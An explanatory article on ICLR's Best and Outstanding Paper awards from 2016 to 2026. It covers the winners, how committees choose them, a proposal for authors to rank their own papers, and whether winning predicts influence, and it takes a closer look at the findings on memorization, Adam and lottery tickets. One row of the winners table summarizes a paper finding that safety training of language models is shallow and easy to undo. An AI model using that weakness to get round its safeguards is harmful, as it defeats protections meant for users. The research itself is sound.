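# ICLR's Best Paper and Outstanding Paper Awards, 2016 to 2026

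## What are ICLR's top paper awards, and which papers have won them?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is an annual meeting of machine-learning researchers and, with NeurIPS and ICML, one of the field's three leading conferences. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun founded it, and it first met in Scottsdale, Arizona, in May 2013. Bengio and LeCun (2013) wrote in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013* that the performance of a machine-learning method depends heavily on how it represents its data, and researchers on that question had no common venue. Reviewing was open from the start. Under the first conference's *Call for Papers*, the organizers published anonymous reviews, and anyone could comment under their own name.

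Accepted papers appear as orals, which are talks, or as posters, which the authors stand beside and explain. An oral marks a higher rating, and only 224 of the 5,357 papers accepted in 2026 were orals (ICLR, 2026). The program chairs run each year's selection. The area chairs under them (1,634 in 2026) each oversee the reviews of a batch of papers and may nominate one for an award.

Nearly all the winning papers concern neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right among examples not used in training. A network generalizes if its test accuracy is high. A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text, which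 is a word or part of a word, and can therefore generate text. In an image model, a token is a patch of the picture. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

Some model designs recur among the winners. Convolutional networks scan an image for local patterns, and recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time. Graph networks work on data made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Transformers relate every token to the others and underlie today's language models. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step.

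### The top award and its neighbors

ICLR's top award was called the Best Paper Award from 2016 to 2019 and has been called the Outstanding Paper Award since 2021. The program chairs announced eight winners under the new name that year without explaining the change (Titov, Murray and colleagues, 2021). ICLR still used the old name in a 2025 press release, which called that year's Outstanding Papers "Best Paper Award Winners" (ICLR, 2025).

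Since 2022, ICLR has also announced honorable mentions, a tier below the winning papers. Liu, Finn and colleagues (2022) named three, Wang (2023), in *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*, named five, and Choi, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, named eleven. ICLR (2025) named three, and Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, named one. Two well-known systems are among the honorable mentions, S4 (2022), a model for long sequences, and SAM 2 (2025), which picks out objects in images and videos.

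The Test of Time award now goes each year to papers published at ICLR ten years earlier. ICLR first gave it in 2024, after the program chairs looked through papers from the 2013 and 2014 conferences (ICLR, 2024).

Workshop prizes can also be confused with the conference's own awards. Workshops are smaller meetings on single topics that run alongside the main conference, 40 of them in 2026, and some give prizes under the same names. The van der Schaar Lab reports an Outstanding Paper Award and a Best Paper Award, both from workshops, in *A Strong Finish at ICLR 2026* (2026). Stanford AI Lab (2026) lists another Outstanding Paper Award, from a workshop on "lifelong agents". None of these papers won the conference's own award, so "Outstanding Paper, ICLR 2026" on a CV could refer to a workshop prize or the conference award.

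### The first award and the missing year

ICLR seems to have given no paper award in its first three years. Its *Conference Proceedings* (2013), *Conference Program* (2014) and schedule (ICLR, 2015) list papers and talks without marking a winner. These documents might not record an award announced only on stage, but the wording of ICLR (2016) also suggests that the awards were new: "This year, the program committee has decided to grant two Best Paper Awards". The awards went to *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) and *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015). The program of ICLR (2017) marks three winning talks, including one on *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017). The schedule of ICLR (2018) marks three more, and the schedule of ICLR (2019) marks two.

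ICLR gave no best paper award in 2020. According to Synced's *ICLR 2020* (2020), an article on an AI news site, the general chair, Alexander Rush, wrote in the conference's group chat that the program chairs had "decided against having best paper this year". He gave no reason. The organizers had just moved the whole meeting from Addis Ababa to the internet in about six weeks, and that may be why, but this is only a guess.

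The number of winners has not grown with the conference. In 2021, eight of 860 accepted papers won awards, about one in 108. In 2026, two of 5,357 did, about one in 2,700.

### The 39 winners

| Year | Paper | Lead authors | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* | Reed and de Freitas | One network learns 21 small programs from worked examples and sorts longer lists than any in its training. |
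| 2016 | *Deep Compression* | Han and colleagues | Pruning, weight sharing and compact coding cut a network's storage 35 to 49 times with no loss of accuracy. |
| 2017 | *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* | Zhang and colleagues | Image networks can fit even random labels perfectly, which traditional accounts of generalization do not explain. |
| 2017 | *Semi-Supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* | Papernot and colleagues | A "student" network learns from the noisy votes of "teachers" trained on private data, which limits what it can leak. |
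| 2017 | *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* | Cai and colleagues | Letting neural programs call themselves makes it possible to prove that they generalize perfectly. |
| 2018 | *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* | Reddi and colleagues | Adam, a popular training algorithm, can fail to converge on simple problems; a variant repairs the flaw. |
| 2018 | *Spherical CNNs* | Cohen and colleagues | A convolutional network for data on a sphere recognizes 3D shapes and predicts energies of molecules. |
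| 2018 | *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* | Al-Shedivat and colleagues | Agents that have learned how to learn adapt to changing surroundings and opponents. |
| 2019 | *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* | Frankle and Carbin | Large networks contain small subnetworks that match the whole when trained alone from their original starting weights. |
| 2019 | *Ordered Neurons* | Shen and colleagues | Ranking the units of a recurrent network helps it pick up the nested phrases of a sentence. |
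| 2021 | *Beyond Fully-Connected Layers with Quaternions* | Zhang and colleagues | Layers built on a generalized form of multiplication need only about 1/n of the usual parameters, for an n the designer picks. |
| 2021 | *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* | Arakelyan and colleagues | A model that has learned only to predict single links between facts can answer multi-step questions. |
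| 2021 | *EigenGame* | Gemp and colleagues | Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data, becomes a game whose equilibrium is the answer. |
| 2021 | *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* | Pfaff and colleagues | A graph network learns to simulate cloth and fluids faster than the software it learned from. |
| 2021 | *Neural Synthesis of Binaural Speech from Mono Audio* | Richard and colleagues | A network turns one-channel speech into two-ear sound that reflects where the speaker stands. |
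| 2021 | *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* | Nitanda and Suzuki | For very wide two-layer networks, a standard training method provably converges at the best possible rate. |
| 2021 | *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* | Wang and colleagues | A common method of automated network design ranks its options by a misleading number; testing each option's effect works better. |
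| 2021 | *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* | Song and colleagues | Equations for gradually adding and removing noise unite earlier diffusion methods. |
| 2022 | *Analytic-DPM* | Bao and colleagues | The best amount of randomness at each step of a diffusion model has a formula, which replaces a slow computation. |
| 2022 | *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* | Papernot and Steinke | Choosing a training method's settings can itself leak personal data; the leak has a provable limit. |
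| 2022 | *Learning Strides in Convolutional Neural Networks* | Riad and colleagues | A network can learn how much to shrink an image between layers, a choice that designers made by trial and error. |
| 2022 | *Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks* | Geerts and Reutter | Rewriting a graph network in a formal "tensor language" makes it easier to work out which graphs it can tell apart. |
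| 2022 | *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making* | Zhao and colleagues | A new family of measures compares two sets of data by how much their difference matters to a decision. |
| 2022 | *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* | Han and colleagues | Exact equations describe how a network's representations of each class shrink toward a single point. |
| 2022 | *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* | Flennerhag and colleagues | A system that learns how to learn can set its own targets; it reached a new best score on Atari games for its type. |
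| 2023 | *Universal Few-shot Learning of Dense Prediction Tasks with Visual Token Matching* | Kim and colleagues | One model learns new pixel-by-pixel tasks, such as estimating depth, from a few examples. |
| 2023 | *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* | Zhang and colleagues | Most graph networks cannot detect the nodes or links whose loss would split a graph; using distances between nodes solves this. |
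| 2023 | *DreamFusion* | Poole and colleagues | An image generator can guide the making of 3D models from text, with no 3D training data. |
| 2023 | *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* | Wijmans and colleagues | Agents that navigate without sight form maps of their surroundings in memory. |
| 2024 | *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* | Kadkhodaie and colleagues | Diffusion models pass from memorizing to generalizing, helped by a built-in bias toward patterns that follow an image's geometry. |
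| 2024 | *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* | Yang and colleagues | Pooled data of many kinds can train one simulator for robotics. |
| 2024 | *Never Train from Scratch* | Amos and colleagues | Transformers look worse on long sequences than they are unless they first get general pretraining. |
| 2024 | *Protein Discovery with Discrete Walk-Jump Sampling* | Frey and colleagues | A generative model designs antibodies, and laboratory tests of binding support the designs. |
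| 2024 | *Vision Transformers Need Registers* | Darcet and colleagues | Image transformers produce artifacts in empty background areas; a few spare tokens remove them. |
| 2025 | *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* | Qi and colleagues | Safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's answer, which makes it easy to undo. |
| 2025 | *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* | Ren and Sutherland | Tracking how one training example shifts a model's other answers helps explain why fine-tuning can increase made-up answers. |
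| 2025 | *AlphaEdit* | Fang and colleagues | Restricting the direction of an edit corrects a fact in a language model while protecting others. |
| 2026 | *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* | Bergsträßer and colleagues | Transformers can describe some patterns far more compactly than standard formal tools can. |
| 2026 | *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* | Laban and colleagues | Leading language models do 39% worse on average when users reveal a task over several turns. |

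### How the subjects shifted

The early winners were mostly about how to build and train neural networks. Reed and de Freitas gave a single network a memory of programs. At each step, the network selects a program to call, the arguments to pass to it, and whether to return control to the caller. To add two numbers, the main program calls one program to add a single column, write the digit and pass on any carry, and then calls another to move one column to the left. They trained the network on examples that showed every call. After training on lists of up to twenty numbers, it could sort much longer ones.

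Han and colleagues shrank existing networks. They first pruned them, deleting the weakest connections and retraining the rest. Then they made the remaining weights share a small set of values, which cut each weight from 32 bits to about 5, and gave the most common values the shortest codes. This reduced the image classifier AlexNet from 240 to 6.9 megabytes. One aim was to save battery life, since fetching a number from main memory took 640 picojoules of energy, compared with 0.9 for an addition. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2019 winner, also studied pruning. The winner most clearly about optimization, the search for good weights, is *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*.

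A paper on diffusion models won each year from 2021 to 2024: *Score-Based Generative Modeling*, *Analytic-DPM*, *DreamFusion*, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues' paper on generalization. A paper on graph networks also won each year from 2021 to 2023. *DreamFusion* creates 3D scenes from text using a diffusion model trained on ordinary captioned images. It renders a rough 3D scene as a flat picture and adds noise, and the diffusion model then estimates how the picture should change to fit the text. The method adjusts the scene accordingly and repeats the process from other angles. Wang quotes a committee member who called it "clever, elegant" and noted that it had already inspired follow-up work.

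Many winners in these years fit neither group. Papernot and Steinke's 2022 paper is about differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Earlier analyses mostly covered a single training run, but in practice researchers train many times with different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of each adjustment) and keep the best run. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, part of the data can skew which settings perform best, so the choice can leak private information even when nobody sees the discarded runs. The paper proves privacy guarantees for the whole search.

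Papers about language models were late to win the top award. In the 2024 list of Choi and colleagues, none of the five winners was about language models, though at least three of the eleven honorable mentions were, including a test for whether a model had trained on a given dataset. In 2025, all three winners were about language models. One of them, *AlphaEdit*, corrects single facts in a trained model. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix W that turns a vector for a subject into a vector for what the model has stored about it. Changing W to fix one fact tends to disturb others. Fang and colleagues therefore put the vectors for the facts they want to keep into a matrix K, and allow only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. Then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output for those facts stays the same.

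Two papers won in 2026. One, by Laban and colleagues, studies language models in conversation. The other, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proves mathematical results about the architecture behind these models. Some people criticized it, but Kamath and colleagues wrote that the committee and other experts found its conceptual message intriguing.

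## How are the winners chosen, and does the choice predict lasting influence?

In 2016 the program chairs picked the winners after hearing from the reviewers and area chairs. ICLR said only that the two papers stood out for their "impressive and original scientific contributions".

By 2021 ICLR had a separate award committee. The program chairs drew up a shortlist from the reviews and sent it to 16 researchers, and the papers that ranked highest won. Titov and colleagues asked these researchers to judge each paper's technical quality and its potential impact, for example whether it opened an exciting direction. ICLR has used a committee every year since, though its size and methods have varied. The figures below come from the announcements by Liu and colleagues, Wang, Choi and colleagues, ICLR and Kamath and colleagues.

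| Year | Committee members | Candidates | Shortlist | Outstanding Papers | Honorable mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 58 | 20, then 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 29 | 67 | about 20, then 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 44 | about 20 | 5 | 11 |
| 2025 | 9 | 36 | not published | 3 | 3 |
| 2026 | 12 | 36 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Most candidates have come from nominations by area chairs or from high review scores. The 2022 pool also included every paper scheduled for a talk. Committees have differed more in how many people read each paper. In 2022, one member read each paper in the first round and a second member read those that advanced, but anyone on the committee could keep a paper in contention by endorsing it. In 2023, every paper on the final list had at least three independent evaluations. The 2024 committee assigned each paper two readers with relevant expertise, who nominated their favorites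 through an anonymous form.

Committees have also differed in the share of candidates they recognized. In 2024, 16 of the 44 candidates received some recognition, compared with three of 36 in 2026.

The stated criteria have also changed, which affects how fair it is to judge the awards by later influence. Liu and colleagues listed "potential for lasting impact" among the reasons for their choices, as did Wang. The 2024 and 2025 committees looked for theoretical insight, practical impact, experimental rigor and exceptional writing, the last of which can be judged without predicting a paper's influence.

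### The 2026 selection, step by step

The 2026 committee based its method on that of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and had five weeks to carry it out. Kamath and colleagues reasoned that specialists in a paper's area can judge it better than even a broad committee.

The program chairs first made a long list of 36 papers. Area chairs had flagged 20 of them as possible winners, and 17 had very high review scores, with one paper in both groups. The overlap is surprisingly small, perhaps because area chairs saw no need to flag papers whose scores already stood out, or because they value different things from reviewers.

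Most of the selection had happened by this point, since the 36 candidates were only 0.7% of the accepted papers. About 99% of the area chairs flagged no papers. Review scores are also noisy. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a second set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. So some papers as good as the winners probably never reached the committee.

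Each of the twelve members then took three papers. They read the papers and the reviews, and consulted the area chair, the senior area chair and one to three researchers who worked on closely related questions. With this advice, a single member could eliminate a paper. Each member could advance at most one, or two in exceptional cases. Five members advanced one paper each and seven advanced none.

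All the members then studied the five remaining papers and voted on whether each should be an Outstanding Paper, an honorable mention or neither. The program chairs looked at the votes and made the final decision, recognizing three papers.

The committee's chair, Gautam Kamath, had a conflict of interest with one of the recognized papers, so he collected the votes but did not cast one. Another member with a conflict sat out both the discussion and the vote. That seems to have left ten voters.

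Kamath and colleagues called the process "inherently subjective" and acknowledged that it could miss excellent work. They added that some of the best research is controversial among experts in its area. This is a problem for a method that relies on expert opinion, because a member who hears from one enthusiastic expert and one hostile one may well advance nothing.

The members could also see who had written each paper. Partway through, one member suggested hiding the names. The committee generally agreed that names should not matter, but ICLR had already announced the accepted papers, and members need to know who wrote a paper to avoid conflicts of interest. The members left the question to future committees.

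The committee had reservations about both winners. Besides the critiques of *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, members discussed the dated models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* but decided that its conclusions and method still applied to the latest models. They also found the practical gains in the honorable mention, a paper on a step in training neural networks, "at times modest".

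### The odds of winning

An accepted paper's chance of winning is the number of winners divided by the number of accepted papers. ICLR's 2016 proceedings contain 80 papers. The 2024 count comes from *ICLR 2024* (2024), a post on a personal website, and the last two counts come from a fact sheet by ICLR (2026).

| Year | Winners ÷ accepted papers | Share | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 ÷ 80 | 2.5% | 1 in 40 |
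| 2021 | 8 ÷ 860 | 0.93% | 1 in 108 |
| 2024 | 5 ÷ 2,260 | 0.22% | 1 in 452 |
| 2025 | 3 ÷ 3,704 | 0.08% | 1 in 1,235 |
| 2026 | 2 ÷ 5,357 | 0.04% | 1 in 2,679 |

ICLR gave two awards in both 2016 and 2026, so the share of papers that won fell only because the conference grew. At the 2016 rate, there would have been 134 winners in 2026. Early on, members of the 2026 committee generally wanted to recognize more than one or two papers because there were so many submissions, but they ended up with three, including the honorable mention. Because so few papers win, readers can infer almost nothing from the fact that a paper did not.

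### A proposal to ask the authors

In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) proposed that conferences ask authors to rank their own papers against each other and use the rankings to help choose best papers. Authors know their papers better than reviewers do, but they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate if asked to score them. Ranking partly avoids this problem because nobody can put every paper first.

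An author with several submissions ranks them before seeing the reviews. If the review scores agree with the ranking, they stay as they are. If not, the mechanism replaces them with the nearest scores that do agree. For review scores y₁, …, yₙ, it finds the adjusted scores r₁, …, rₙ that minimize

(y₁ − r₁)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²,

on the condition that no paper ends up below one that its author ranked lower. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, give the example of an author whose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and who ranks the third paper above the second. The 7 and the 4 are then in the wrong order, so both become 5.5, their average. The adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

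An author has a reason to rank honestly because a false ranking can lower their best score, and with it the chance of an award. If two papers deserve an 8 and a 4 and reviewers score them correctly, an honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, but ranking the weaker paper first turns both into 6. Wen and colleagues proved more generally that when each author may nominate only one paper, honesty gives the best result on average, provided that a higher score never hurts and that review errors are equally likely to affect any of the author's papers. They also proved that the adjustment never lowers the score of the paper ranked first.

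With two or more nominations, honesty is an author's best strategy only if the author's utility is also convex, meaning that an extra point is worth at least as much at the top of the scale as lower down. Otherwise, since scores of 8 and 4 have the same total as 6 and 6, an author who would prefer two good scores to one excellent score has a reason to lie.

In ICLR's reviews from 2019 to 2023, Wen and colleagues found that the chance of acceptance levels off once a paper's average score passes about 7, while the chance of an award climbs ever more steeply. The steeper climb is not strong evidence, however, because they fitted a logistic curve, which always bends upward while the probability is below one half, and awards are so rare that the curve would hardly ever rise above that.

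They recommend one nomination per author. Because papers usually have several authors, the procedure starts with the author who has the most papers, adjusts those papers' scores, sets the papers aside and repeats with the rest. The award committee would see both the original and adjusted scores and would still make the decision.

So far, the evidence that this method picks better papers comes from simulations. Wen and colleagues invented papers of known quality, assigned authors to them using the real pattern of co-authorship at ICLR 2021, and added random error to the review scores. Choosing by adjusted scores found better papers than choosing by raw scores in every setting, and the advantage grew as the reviews became noisier. But the simulated authors all knew the true quality of their papers and ranked them honestly. Real co-authors may disagree, and a professor may not want to rank one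 student's paper above another's.

A second version let the committee see the rankings and favored papers that all their authors had put first. In one setting with ten winners, this version did worse than the raw scores. Wen and colleagues suggest it did so because it could not easily pick two papers by the same author.

As of January 2026, no conference had tried the method for awards. ICML's 2026 policy was to use the adjusted scores only to flag papers whose authors and reviewers strongly disagreed, so that area chairs could check the reviews.

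### Can authors pick out their most influential papers?

The proposal depends on authors being good judges of their own work, which Weijie Su and colleagues tested at ICML 2023. This is not independent evidence, because Su devised the mechanism and is an author of both papers and of ICML's policy.

Just after the submission deadline, researchers asked authors with more than one submission to rank their own papers, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. The researchers then counted citations over 16 months for the 1,527 papers they could match to a citation database. Papers that authors ranked first had 20 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 (77%) were the first choice of at least one author. The 797 authors in this sample could have ranked at most 797 papers first, or 52% of the total, so 77% is well above chance.

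The difference remained when Su and colleagues excluded self-citations, and the two groups of papers had appeared online at about the same time. Authors may also promote their favorite papers more. Su and colleagues doubt that publicity at the conference explains the difference, because it was already present in the first two months, before most papers prompted by the conference could have appeared. But authors can start promoting a paper long before a conference.

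Su and colleagues also conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. The evidence for this is clearer among rejected papers than among accepted ones, which are the only papers that can win awards. Among accepted papers, authors' first choices averaged 27.4 citations and their last choices 13.8. Grouping papers by their final review scores instead gave averages of 25.6 and 17.6. Only the difference by authors' rankings was statistically significant. Much of the contrast comes from a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and the reviewers scored below the authors' other papers. With 280 authors in this comparison, counting that paper once adds 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it is in. Without it, the gap would be about 10 citations by authors' rankings and 11 by review scores.

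Authors' rankings of their own papers could still help an award committee, because authors and reviewers often disagree. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), by many of the same researchers, reports that for 42.2% of authors, the paper they ranked last had initial review scores at least as high as the one they ranked first.

### Do the winners prove influential?

ICLR's Test of Time award offers one check on whether Best Paper choices predict lasting influence, because its judges can see what became of a paper over ten years. In 2024, ICLR gave the first one to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, which introduced the variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. The runner-up was *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which drew attention to how tiny changes to an input can fool a network. The 2025 winner was *Adam* (ICLR, 2025), which introduced a training algorithm. One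 of the 2018 Best Papers identified a flaw in it. The 2025 runner-up was *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, which introduced a form of attention, the mechanism on which transformers were later based.

ICLR (2026) named two winners and no runner-up. One was the paper on DCGAN, an early system for generating varied, realistic images. The other, *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced DDPG, an algorithm that learns by trial and error to turn raw sensor data into smooth physical movements.

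Only the 2026 award can be compared directly with the top award, because the earlier ones went to papers from 2013 to 2015, when ICLR seems to have given no paper award. Neither DCGAN nor DDPG was a Best Paper in 2016, or even among the 15 talks on that year's schedule.

This is only weak evidence against the 2016 choices. Two papers picked at random from the 80 would have a 95% chance of including neither Best Paper (78/80 × 77/79) and a 66% chance of including none of the 15 talks (65/80 × 64/79). Even fairly good judges could easily have missed both papers. The next comparison should come in 2027, when the three winners from 2017 reach their tenth year.

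*CausalCite* (2023), a larger test covering ten leading AI conferences, compares each of 74 best papers with five random papers from the same conference and year. It uses citations to estimate how much an earlier paper affected later ones. This estimate had a correlation of 0.348 with best paper awards and 0.639 with Test of Time awards, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of that difference is to be expected, because Test of Time judges can look up a paper's citations before they choose.

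The lower figure still means that best papers tended to have more influence than randomly chosen ones. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the award committees, because ranking papers by review score might also beat a random choice. A fairer comparison would be between the winners and other papers with high scores.

*Does the Venue of Scientific Conferences Leverage their Impact?* (2021), a large study of computer science conferences, found that a conference's record of best paper awards helped predict citations to its papers. This conference-level finding doesn't show whether the winning papers themselves were cited more than the rest.

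Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence. Researchers cite papers they disagree with and cite standard methods out of habit. A paper in a crowded area has more potential citers than an equally good one in a small area. Su and colleagues studied a period of sixteen months, which is short compared with the ten years before a Test of Time award.

An award may raise a paper's citations by bringing it new readers, so a winner's later citations could partly reflect the prize rather than the committee's foresight. One way to separate the two would be to compare winners with papers that nearly won. Honorable mentions are a poor comparison group because they get publicity too, and ICLR's 2026 announcement did not name the two finalists that received no recognition.

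## What did the best-known winners on how neural networks work find, and has it held up?

Five of the best-known winning papers on how neural networks work have drawn enough follow-up research to check whether their findings apply as broadly as they first seemed to.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so they could in principle memorize the examples and learn nothing else. Yet they usually do well on new examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which won in 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much networks can memorize. They replaced every label in two standard sets of images with a random one, so that a frog might be labeled "truck", and then trained the same networks with the same settings.

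CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are the results for versions of a convolutional network called Inception:

| Images and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

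Random labels contain nothing that carries over to new images, so test accuracy fell to chance. But the networks still fitted the training set, and training took only modestly longer.

This undercuts a standard way of explaining generalization. Many guarantees in learning theory limit the gap between training and test accuracy by measuring how flexible a family of models is. One measure, Rademacher complexity, is the best fit to random labels that any model h in the family can reach on n examples, averaged over labels σᵢ that are +1 or −1 at random:

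average over σ of the maximum over h of [σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)] / n

A family of models that can fit any labels scores 1, the maximum, so the guarantee allows any test accuracy. Another measure, uniform stability, is how much replacing one training example changes the trained model. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the network with 85.75% test accuracy from the one with 9.78%.

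Regularization, a group of techniques that discourage memorizing, was another possible explanation for generalization. When Zhang and colleagues turned it off, test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 85.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.84% to 59.80% on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop is large, but a network that classifies about 60% of images correctly among 1,000 classes is still generalizing.

Researchers have since mostly argued about what follows from the experiment. The experiment rules out guarantees that depend only on what a family of networks could fit. Guarantees that depend on the particular network that training produces are still possible, because true and random labels lead to different weights. Zhang and colleagues tested whether smaller weights overall could explain lower test error, using a simpler model that recognizes handwritten digits. A better way of representing the digits halved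 the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390 instead of falling.

An early reply, *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), offered tight guarantees based on validation data (examples held back from training). Such a guarantee can show that a network generalizes, but not why. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reported that extensive research had improved understanding but had not produced a satisfactory explanation.

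A more recent argument is that traditional theory looks worse than it is because researchers measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) discusses double descent, a related puzzle in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity, and that suitable regularization should remove the effect. If so, the old trade-off between flexible and simple models may hold under a better measure, but theorists would still have to find one. Zhang and colleagues had described such a measure as missing in 2016.

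### The simple problem that defeats Adam

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Adam, which won ICLR's Test of Time award in 2025, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then subtracts αm/√v from the weight, where α sets the step size. The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1, and higher values give older gradients more influence. Dividing by √v makes the steps more even across weights, so weights with small gradients still move.

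Reddi, Kale and Kumar's *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, a 2018 winner reposted in 2019, showed that Adam can fail even with a single weight. In their example, the weight x lies between −1 and 1. The error is Cx at the first step and −x at each of the next two, with C greater than 2, and then the cycle repeats. The errors in one cycle add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1 and the worst is x = 1.

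Take C = 3, for which their proof uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. The gradients are 3, −1 and −1. After a few cycles v settles at about 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07 for the three steps. Adam therefore makes these moves:

- down by 3α/√8.21, or about 1.05α
- up by α/√1.72, or about 0.76α
- up by α/√1.07, or about 0.97α

Each cycle raises x by about 0.68α until it reaches its upper limit of 1. The large gradient points the right way, but dividing by √v shrinks it to about the size of the two small, misleading ones.

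Reddi and colleagues' fix, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, the largest v stays near 8.21, so x moves down by 1.05α and up by 0.35α twice, heading for −1. They also tried more common settings (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99) on a problem where the gradient is 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. Adam again went to the worst point, while AMSGrad went to the best.

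The example contradicted the convergence proof in the original Adam paper, which relied on the false assumption that the effective step size never grows. AMSGrad's proof was also flawed because it mishandled settings that change during training. Tran and Le (2019) pointed this out and supplied a new proof in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*.

The 2018 result covered only settings with β₁ < √β₂, and some of its examples needed very large gradients. Heilman and Mohanty removed both limits in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026). They proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂, Adam drifts to the worst point when the gradients repeat 2 + δ, −1, −1 for a small enough δ > 0. Newer algorithms such as AdamW and Muon fail in the same way. The harm can be slight, though, because the average error exceeds the best possible by only 2δ/3.

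All these examples fix Adam's settings first and then find a problem on which it fails, whereas practitioners tune the settings to the problem they have, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026). They proved that for a given class of problems, unmodified Adam converges if β₂ is high enough and β₁ < √β₂. How high β₂ must be depends on the problem, and training on smaller batches of data requires a higher value. If β₂ is too low, Adam can diverge. Convergence here means reaching, or getting close to, a point where the slope is zero, which may not be the best point overall.

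This probably explains why practitioners kept Adam. The developers of GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 successfully trained their models using Adam or AdamW with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, even though the 2018 paper proves that, with these settings, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimal solution. AMSGrad has better convergence guarantees, but Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

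### Small networks inside large ones

Han and colleagues' 2016 winner had shown that a trained network can lose most of its connections without losing accuracy. But researchers found the pruned networks hard to train from scratch, so pruning did nothing to make training cheaper. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2019 winner, asked whether such a small network could have learned on its own. Their procedure has four steps:

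1. Give a large network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune it by deleting the weights closest to zero, usually about 20% of those left.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values and train again.

Repeating the last three steps gives smaller and smaller subnetworks. Frankle and Carbin called a subnetwork a "winning ticket" if it matched the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. They hypothesized that every large, randomly initialized network contains one.

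Frankle and Carbin's first network classified handwritten digits and had 266,000 weights. Its subnetworks learned fastest with 21% of the weights left, and they still matched the full network with 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same subnetworks new random starting weights, the subnetworks learned more slowly and began to lose accuracy with 21% of the weights left. So the original starting values mattered, as well as which connections were kept.

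The procedure worked less reliably on deeper networks. On VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, it found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. When Frankle and Carbin raised the rate gradually at the start of training, it found tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights. On another deep network, it found none at the original learning rate even with this change.

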